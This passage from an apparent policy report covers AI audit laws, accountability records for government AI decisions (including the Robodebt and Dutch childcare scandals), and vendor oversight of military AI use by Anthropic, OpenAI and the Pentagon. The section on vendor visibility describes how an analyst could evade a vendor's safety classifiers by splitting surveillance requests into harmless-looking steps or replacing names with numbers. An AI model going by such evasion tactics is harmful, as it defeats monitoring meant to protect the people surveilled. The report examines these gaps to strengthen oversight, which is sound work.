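The contrast between the two laws suggests that how a law sets its scope matters a great deal. The EU decided which platforms had to undergo audits, and those platforms were audited. New York City let employers decide whether its law applied to them, and almost nobody outside those companies knows who should have complied. Illinois is closer to the EU on this point because it sets computing and revenue thresholds and requires large developers to register with the state each year.

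A developer that found a more efficient training method might still avoid the law by building an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, which would not count as a frontier model. Developers can narrow what the audit covers even more easily, because they write the framework. A better law would list decisions that every audit must cover, including exceptions for governments and admissions to restricted programmes, whether or not the company's own documents mention them.

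A clearly scoped audit requirement achieves little if nobody checks compliance. New York City's regulator reviewed 32 companies under the city's law and found only one violation. The EU's enforcer has been much more active, and X's fine gives other platforms a reason to take a negative audit seriously. In Illinois, enforcement depends on whether the attorney general reads the reports and asks for the parts that developers have removed. If the attorney general does nothing, people harmed by a model can't sue under the act.

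The size of the penalty matters too. Illinois can fine a developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which is no more than an AAL-2 audit would cost. A developer that cared only about money might therefore gain nothing by paying for a thorough audit instead of risking the fine. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of turnover, which would be $30 million for a company with $500 million in revenue.

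Even an active regulator needs qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool of candidates considerably in the short term, because accountants may lack expertise in AI safety while safety researchers may lack audit experience or institutional independence. Crowell & Moring notes that the law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unless someone writes such standards for the most capable AI systems before 2028, each auditor will have to decide what the phrase means.

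Some states have begun to prepare for outside audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two Californian measures from 2026. One directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and the other creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. These measures could help Illinois if they produce usable standards in time, though being on a register only shows that an auditor met the conditions for joining.

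### The case against compulsory audits

Cost is the most common objection to a mandate and probably the weakest one for the largest developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois would cover 0.2% of its revenue, plus staff time. The objection is much stronger for small companies, and Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut them out, but the Illinois audit requirement doesn't apply to them.

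A more serious objection is that AI auditing isn't ready to be required by law. Trump told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If a legislature chooses an audit method now, companies may spend years satisfying a test that no longer measures anything useful. But companies can look for the auditor with the easiest method if the law leaves that choice open, as Illinois largely has.

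A law could avoid both problems by specifying only what auditors must establish and having a public body keep the methods up to date. Audits of decisions rely mostly on ordinary investigation, so lawmakers could require them now and add tests of the models as methods improve.

Waiting for mature standards can also delay them, because standards tend to develop through practice. Illinois has in effect given the field about 18 months between the signing of the law and the start of the audit duty. That is a reasonable compromise, though the first mandatory reports won't appear until 2028, when companies will be selling models quite different from today's.

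The strongest objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none, because readers may mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. When someone like the engineer complains, a border agency could point to a report that the developer "substantially complied" with the law, even though the auditor never looked at the agency's exception.

Voluntary audits carry the same risk, and the company has even more control over what they cover. Under the accord, one company might hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both could claim to have kept their promise. A mandate can at least require every report to state its scope in the same form. Illinois already requires auditors to describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. It could also require the public summary to begin with a short statement of which high-risk decisions the auditor did not examine.

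## How can a government decision made with AI be traced to the people responsible?

When a government agency wrongly suspends someone's benefits after an AI system has flagged their claim, most of the explanation is in the records of the agency and its contractors. An audit of the system's developer, even a compulsory one, does not cover those records. An accountability chain is the set of linked records and duties that connect an AI output to the people who supplied, authorised, used and reviewed it.

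### Following one benefit claim

Imagine that a benefits agency hires a contractor to screen claims for fraud, and the contractor builds its tool on a developer's language model. In May the tool flags a cleaner who receives a wage top-up, because the earnings she declared are lower than those on her employer's payroll return. The employer had filed another worker's wages under her number. An officer suspends her payments, and she appeals. Whoever hears the appeal would need the following records.

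| Link | Record needed | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Who supplies what, who must keep which logs and for how long, who may inspect them | Agency and contractor. The contractor's terms with the developer may stay between those two |
| Approved purpose | What the agency may use the tool for, the tests it relied on, the signature of the official who accepted the risk | Agency |
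| Model version | The exact version, the contractor's instructions to it and the score that triggers a flag, with the date of each change | Developer and contractor |
| Input | The claim and payroll data as the model received them, before anyone corrected them | Contractor; the agency has the originals |
| Output | The flag, the score and any reasons, as the officer saw them | Contractor, unless the agency copies them to the case file |
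| Official's action | Who suspended the payments, when, what else they read and why they agreed with the flag | Agency |
| Notice | A letter saying that software flagged the claim, on what facts, and how to challenge it | Agency and claimant |
| Appeal | The decision, the reasons and whether anyone fixed the cause of the error | Agency or tribunal |

Explaining the flag in the cleaner's case requires the original input. If the employer corrects its return in June and the contractor keeps only current data, a rerun will produce no flag and nobody will be able to explain the first one. A rerun may also be impossible because developers retire old versions of their models, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. The contractor therefore has to save the input and output when the flag is produced.

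Contractors hold such records in many cases. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed US government AI uses that had details of how they were developed. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, notes that vendors sometimes introduced AI capabilities when agencies had specified no AI requirements. Those agencies may have no record of an approved purpose for the AI.

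The agency's best chance to secure the records is before it signs the contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's buying, has had a standard clause for contracts involving language models in effect since 19 October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the main contractor stays responsible for compliance and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs worse. A contractor that considers a new version no worse could apparently switch to it without reporting it, so an agency that wants a full version history should ask for it separately.

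The clause is also less clear about logs than the March draft, which counted logs and metadata as government data, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The final definition of data outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information", according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note from the law firm Wiley. A contractor could argue that this phrase covers its record of what the model received and when. Agencies could avoid the argument by specifying in the contract which logs they need.

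General law on government records may not require agencies to keep the records needed to trace a decision made with AI. Using AI does not automatically create a federal record, according to US National Archives guidance described in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). The guidance sets out when agencies should preserve AI-related material but offers no single rule for every case.

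Even when the file names an officer, that officer may not be the person most responsible. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). If the cleaner's officer had 40 seconds for each flag, the manager who set that workload is more responsible than the officer who clicked "suspend". The agency should record who made each decision, how long officers spend on flagged claims and how often they disagree with the tool.

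### A log that exposes later changes

By the time the cleaner's appeal is heard, someone at the agency or the contractor may have had months to alter the records. A tamper-evident log makes such changes much harder to hide. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing even one letter almost certainly gives a different one. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly write a false entry with the same hash as the true one.

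If the entries are e₁, e₂ and e₃, and H is the method that calculates fingerprints, then

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), h₃ = H(e₃, h₂).

Each fingerprint depends on its entry and the fingerprint before it, so it also depends on everything earlier in the log. The cleaner's log might look like this, with invented fingerprints much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
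|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May, 09:12: model version 3.2 flags claim 5107 | none | a41f |
| 2 | 6 May, 10:05: officer 26 suspends payment without opening the payroll file | a41f | 7c09 |
| 3 | 7 May, 16:30: agency sends letter to claimant | 7c09 | e2d5 |

After the cleaner complains, a manager changes entry 2 to say that the officer opened the payroll file first. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now 19b8, but entry 3 still carries 7c09. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprints will see that the two don't match and that someone has changed the log.

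A manager with full control of the log can make the forged log consistent by replacing 7c09 with 19b8 in entry 3. This changes that entry's fingerprint from e2d5 to, say, 5f30. In a longer log she would also have to recalculate every later entry, but a computer can do that in moments.

To catch her, someone outside the agency needs a copy of e2d5 from before the change. The agency could send its latest fingerprint to the national audit office every night, and the office would discover the forgery when it later compared e2d5 with 5f30. The fingerprint alone doesn't reveal the cleaner's file, which helps with privacy, but restoring the original wording would require an outside body to hold a protected copy of the log itself. The manager could also still rewrite anything added since the last fingerprint was sent.

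The idea is old and fairly cheap to carry out. In 1995 Surety, a company that certifies the dates of digital documents, began printing a fingerprint of its records every week in the *New York Times*. Nobody could then change the records undetected without also changing thousands of printed newspapers.

Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false from the start. If the software writes "payroll file opened" whenever an officer ticks a box, the log will preserve that entry just as securely when the officer never opened the file. It would be better for the software to record the opening of the file directly.

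The log also can't reveal a use that nobody recorded. An official might run a list of claimants through a separate account that isn't connected to the log, and every fingerprint would still match. An auditor could look for such use by comparing the log with a count that someone else keeps. If the developer billed the contractor for 10,400 requests in May but the log contains 9,900, the contractor must explain the other 500. Some may be harmless tests or repeats after a failed connection, so the log should record those too.

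This comparison works only if both sides count the same thing. One claim may require several requests, and a contractor on a fixed fee may not receive an itemised bill. If the model runs on the agency's own computers, there may be no bill, so the auditor would have to measure network traffic or computing use instead.

### What four sets of rules require

The main rules in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada each require parts of the chain linking a decision to the people responsible. None requires a tamper-evident log, and all exempt national security uses or limit their disclosure.

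| | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "High-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Listed high-risk uses, including decisions about eligibility for public benefits | Tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly | Systems that assist or replace an official's judgement in administrative decisions |
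| Main records | Tests, an impact assessment, an internal review and a signed acceptance of risk | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months; for public bodies, an assessment of effects on fundamental rights | A description of the tool, its data, its supplier and its responsible owner | An impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels; documentation of its decisions |
| What the affected person gets | Human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Notice that the system was used; an explanation on request if the decision significantly affects her | A public record to look up | Notice before the decision and an explanation afterwards |
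| What the public gets | A yearly inventory of uses and summaries of waivers | Entries in an EU database, with a non-public section for policing and migration | The record | The impact assessment |
| Start | April 2025; safeguards due by 3 April 2026 | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI built into products | Mandatory for central departments since 2024 | April 2019, with compliance due a year later |

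Under the American memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, AI is presumed to be high-impact if an agency uses it as a principal basis for detecting benefit fraud. The agency must then test the tool, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, provide human oversight and appeals, and let users and the public comment. A reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool examines the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk. In the cleaner's case, that signature would be the clearest link between her suspended payments and a senior person who chose to allow the tool.

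An agency can avoid some or all of these requirements in several ways. An official can conclude in writing that the output isn't a principal basis for decisions. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate that power, and must confirm each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilot projects are also exempt if the chief AI officer approves them. Otherwise the agency must stop using a tool that doesn't comply.

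*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the Biden and Trump administrations' AI rules to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. One important difference is that the 2024 Biden memorandum told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them, while the current memorandum keeps appeals but doesn't include notice among its minimum safeguards. This makes appeals less useful, because a cleaner, for example, might never think to question a payroll match if she doesn't know a computer made it.

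The EU's rules would give her more. A public body must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, assign competent staff to oversee the system and register its use. The AI Act also has a broader test of which systems count as high-risk. A company can argue that a listed system isn't high-risk because it doesn't materially influence decisions, but it can't argue this if the system profiles people, as a fraud score for individual claimants almost certainly does.

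However, Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry trade body, reports that the EU has postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for many disputes. If the agency suspends a claimant's payments in May and she learns why in December, it may already have lawfully deleted the evidence.

A record under the UK's standard should name any outside supplier and the senior official responsible for the tool, but it describes the tool in general rather than any one decision. Canada's directive deals most directly with contractors, requiring departments to keep the right to access and test a supplier's software when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. It also requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest impact levels.

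### How complete are the public records?

American agencies outside defence and intelligence reported more than 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, 69% more than the year before. They classed 445 as high-impact. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed. A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, but outsiders can't tell whether it exists.

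Some agencies have since filled in the blank fields. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline of 3 April 2026. The Department of Veterans Affairs had completed the fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, though its inventory showed no completed independent review. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor posted an update.

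The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in late July, almost four months late. It generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact uses, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes some odd changes. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact, gave no reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. OMB's memorandum requires agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and its justification, as far as the law allows. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled its licence-plate tracker as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields too. The agency also disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, a year before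 the public inventory showed this.

Reclassification is probably a bigger weakness than missing fields, because it can remove the duty to fill them in. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of the roughly 207 they had previously classed as affecting rights or safety. In more than half of those cases, agencies said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that, across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies also decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's list presumed they were.

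Some of these decisions may be right, since a search tool that finds documents for an officer is different from one that scores a claimant. But Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list, yet the Office of Personnel Management has said that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Logs could help settle such disputes, for instance if they showed that officers accept 98% of a tool's flags within a minute.

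Formal waivers, by contrast, are rare. FedScoop found that most agencies didn't mention them and that the Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. The department had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Agencies may have few waivers because they are meeting the rules. But an agency that can relabel a tool as not high-impact also has little reason to ask for a waiver, which it must justify to OMB and renew every year.

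OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives every use an identification number but lets agencies remove it from the public version of the inventory, which makes changes harder to follow. Agencies may also replace the contact person's email address with a general one. The list of fields doesn't include the model version or the name of the official who accepted the risk. The cleaner could therefore learn from the inventory that her agency screens for fraud and perhaps which company supplied the tool, but not who approved it or whether it had flagged her.

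Auditors have been finding gaps in agencies' AI inventories for years. In the inventories for the 2022 fiscal year, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data at 15 of 20 agencies. MeriTalk (2026), citing a later GAO review, reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and posted its first in March 2026. That first inventory coincided with continued pressure from auditors, but FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that six months later the agency's inspector general was still asking for better classification of high-impact uses.

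Other countries have had similar trouble. A committee of British MPs reported in March 2025 that the UK's public repository held only 33 records that January, almost a year after the government made them compulsory for departments. In Canada, researchers at Western University had counted 303 automated tools across government by 2024, when the official portal held 18 impact assessments. Many of those tools may not have needed an assessment, so the gap doesn't measure noncompliance. As with New York City's hiring law, the public can't tell how many records there should be.

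### Robodebt

Two benefit scandals show how much harm can follow when the information needed to trace a decision to the people responsible exists but nobody puts it together. The software in Australia's Robodebt scheme was too simple to count as AI by most definitions. From 2015 to 2019 the government compared benefit recipients' reported income with annual figures from the tax office, and often used an average to decide whether they owed money.

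Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second. Robodebt would have divided her income by the year's 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. She would have appeared to be hiding income while on benefits, and the government would have sent her a debt notice. Staff had previously done more to check such discrepancies, but under Robodebt recipients usually had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier.

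The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In December 2014, government lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, yet the proposal that went to cabinet a few months later said no new legislation was necessary. An outside law firm reached a similar conclusion in draft advice in 2018, but the department never asked the firm to finalise it.

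Appeals didn't make the problem widely known either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare cases, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't rely on the ruling. A challenge might have produced a public precedent, but the department didn't bring one. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that one woman's debt was invalid.

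The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, established much of who had known what. It could compel officials and ministers to testify and hand over documents. Without the old legal advice and briefing papers, it would have had to rely on witnesses' memories. The 2014 advice had been in government files throughout the scheme but had not stopped it. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

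### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare benefits, often the full amount over a small mistake. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's risk score. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), received no information about why they had scored highly. The official therefore couldn't have explained the selection to a parent or noticed that nationality had influenced it.

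The model was only part of the problem. Many parents came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and the country's highest administrative court accepted the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. Parents' appeals failed for years. Some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

As in Australia, there had been a warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, wrote a memo saying that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate a group of parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020, during a parliamentary inquiry. The inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament itself and the courts in its report, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. That was a serious political consequence, but it didn't identify who chose nationality as a risk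 factor or who ignored the memo.

The Dutch data protection authority examined the model more directly, and concluded in 2020 that the tax administration had processed applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. It later imposed a fine of €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. The country now has a public register of algorithms, but in October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that only 5% of the 433 AI systems it found at 70 government bodies were in the register.

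Both inquiries uncovered facts that ordinary appeals had not, but they followed years of work by journalists, lawyers and members of parliament on behalf of a very large number of victims. A government won't set up a royal commission for one cleaner with a mismatched payroll record, so the tribunal that hears her appeal would need the power to order the contractor to produce its logs. It would also need a duty to publish its ruling if the same fault could affect other claimants.

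## Who can check military and secret uses of AI?

Someone harmed by a secret use of AI may not know there was a decision to appeal. If an intelligence analyst uses a model to pick out a traveller for surveillance, the request, the model's answer and the analyst's reasons are likely to be classified. Most of the people cleared to read them work for the government that made the request. The company that supplied the model may be the only organisation outside the government that can see any of what happened. In 2026 there was a public fight over how much a supplier may forbid.

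### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for national security customers, but its contracts still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The two positions conflict even if nobody at the Pentagon planned either banned use, because a contractual ban lets a vendor object to uses that the law allows.

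Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites a court opinion for the following events. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in the department's systems presented a "significant supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

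The government did much more than cancel a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk, ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

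Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, according to Parloff, who covers the litigation for *Lawfare*. It has won in one court and lost in the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In the summer she ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI. She called the administrative record that the government had submitted to justify its actions "slim".

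The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and in April it declined to suspend the other designation (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the department obtains vital AI during a military conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

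On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

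Much of the legal argument concerns what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The technology industry's concern is more practical. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves all contractors less certain where they stand.

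The two courts reviewed the exclusion of a supplier, which is a public act with an obvious victim. They did not decide whether any military use of Claude was lawful or whether the Pentagon had followed Anthropic's two bans, and nobody has brought them a secret use to review.

### What OpenAI's contract promises

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and amended it on 2 March. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main clauses, so outsiders can compare them with the company's description of its limits. OpenAI describes three "red lines", saying its technology will not carry out mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, but the quoted clauses set narrower limits.

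| Promise | Published terms | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | OpenAI does not install its models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field | To see where the model runs |
| OpenAI's own safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses, and supplies no "guardrails off" model | To test the installed version with forbidden requests |
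| Cleared staff | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part | A list of those staff and what they may see |
| No defence intelligence agencies | The National Security Agency (NSA) and similar bodies need a new agreement | A list of accounts with access |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | A ruling on what the policy requires |
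| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions for which the same authorities require human approval | A ruling on which decisions those are |
| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" | The logs, the purpose of each search and a legal judgement |

An engineer with the right access could check the first four promises without settling any legal question. The others depend on what the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires, and the clause that governs them all allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

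The weapons clause forbids only what another rule already forbids. The main such rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander satisfies this requirement by launching a weapon that then picks its own targets, and that no policy therefore requires human control of each strike.

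The Pentagon can also rewrite its directive. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen its limits. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing weapons before deployment cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may resolve this, but a reader of the published clauses could reasonably conclude that later policy changes could alter the human-control standard but not the testing standard.

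The March amendment fixed a weakness in the rules on surveillance. The February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" without making clear whether data bought from a broker, such as a phone's location history, counted as private. The new language expressly covers tracking with "commercially acquired" personal information, but it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. If an analyst asks the model to summarise a foreign suspect's messages and half the people in them are American, the department could say it had not deliberately tracked those Americans.

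OpenAI says the negotiations made clear that the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal. That is somewhat reassuring, but the government's view of what is legal can be secret and wrong. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law that let the government obtain business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. A secret court accepted the argument that nearly all call records were relevant. The public learned of the programme in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it. During those nine years, a vendor that had promised to support "all lawful purposes" would have had the secret court's ruling that the programme was lawful.

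### What a vendor can see, and what it can do

OpenAI says its arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Running the model on servers that OpenAI can monitor, instead of handing over a copy, makes this claim more credible. A vendor whose model runs on the customer's isolated machines may see nothing of how it is used.

Even a vendor that sees every request would miss a lot. Suppose an analyst gives the model 200 names and asks it to match them to phone locations. A classifier could flag the request as possible surveillance, but it could not tell from the text whether the people are American, whether a court has approved the search or what the analyst will do with the results. To avoid attention, the analyst could split the work into steps that each look harmless, or replace the names with numbers.

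A researcher with a security clearance could ask the analyst for an explanation, but a clearance does not entitle anyone to read every secret at that level. Officials also restrict access to people who need the information for their work, and they decide who those people are. OpenAI's published terms put its researchers "in the loop" but do not specify whether they may open case files, how many requests they review or whom they tell if they find a violation.

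The company also relies on cloud-only deployment to rule out fully autonomous weapons, which it says would need a model on the device itself. That is a good argument about a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a weaker one about a weapon with a reliable connection, which could receive instructions from a distant server. The argument does not apply to target lists. A model in the cloud could recommend 50 targets to an officer who approves each in a few seconds. The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The officer's approval keeps this arrangement outside that definition, and probably outside OpenAI's ban on "independently" directing weapons, however little judgement the officer exercises.

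OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, though it doesn't expect that to happen. Ending the contract over one bad use would be drastic, because it would cut off thousands of legitimate users and the vendor would lose whatever view it had of how its AI was used. Making the threat is also harmful to the vendor, as Anthropic has discovered. And the Pentagon has alternatives, since it reached agreements in May with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. OpenAI had asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms, but outsiders can't tell from that request what the others accepted. Given Hegseth's January order, most of the contracts probably include "any lawful use".

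A vendor has some options short of ending its contract. Its classifiers can block a request, and its staff can take a concern up the chain of command. American law also gives contractors' employees protected ways to report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress. The company can't publish classified facts, so it may have to object publicly to a use without saying what the use was.

### Memorandum 11

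On 5 June 2026 President Trump further limited vendors' options. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaces a memorandum issued under President Biden, directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and from several suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on, or to materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval.

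The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* points out that, under the memorandum, a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. On one reading, the wording goes further: government approval matters only for modifications, and a vendor is barred from holding any power to block use. The memorandum also targets capabilities, so a company could violate it by keeping an off switch that it never uses.

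This is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI says about its contract. The company cites its "full discretion" over its safeguards and its ability to update its classifiers as reasons to trust the arrangement. Suppose OpenAI found that its model was confusing ambulances with military trucks in aerial photographs and added a filter that refused requests to identify them. OpenAI would call this a safety update, but a commander who had relied on the model that morning might say the company had degraded a system in the middle of an operation. Judge Katsas accepted almost the same fear about Anthropic as a reason for excluding it.

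The government and the vendor could list in the contract the kinds of request that the model will refuse, so that any such refusal is behavior the government has already approved. The contract could also set how quickly the government must answer when the vendor wants to add to the list. But the vendor would no longer have full discretion, and the government could withhold approval from a safeguard because it would block something the government wants to do. The memorandum does not itself change OpenAI's February contract, so the conflict is more likely to arise when the Pentagon negotiates a renewal or a new agreement.

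Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, but must report it to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the provision as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and many readers have connected it with Anthropic. A vendor that raised several reasonable objections might worry that together they would count as a pattern.

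The memorandum relies on the chain of command instead of vendors' restrictions. It forbids using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and holds "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" responsible for making sure personnel obey. This has advantages, because a commander, unlike a software company, knows the purpose of a use, can stop it immediately and can be disciplined for breaking the rules. The memorandum also requires systems to be "controllable", which it defines as allowing people to monitor their operation and take corrective action, so somebody in the government should be able to see what the systems did.

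The person who answers for a use of AI may be the person who wanted it, and the memorandum sets up no outside reviewer. It also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. But it ordered officials to write a governance policy within 90 days, with reporting requirements and as much consistency with the rules for civilian agencies as is appropriate. A classified annex was due at the same time. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the document only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Senator Elizabeth Warren has demanded hearings, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

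### Directive 3000.09 and the defence bill

The memorandum gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Officials and specialists disagree about what the directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for a more modest update to its definitions. The definitions matter because a system that falls outside them is not subject to the requirements that depend on them. The new version could also change what OpenAI's undated reference to "Department policy" means.

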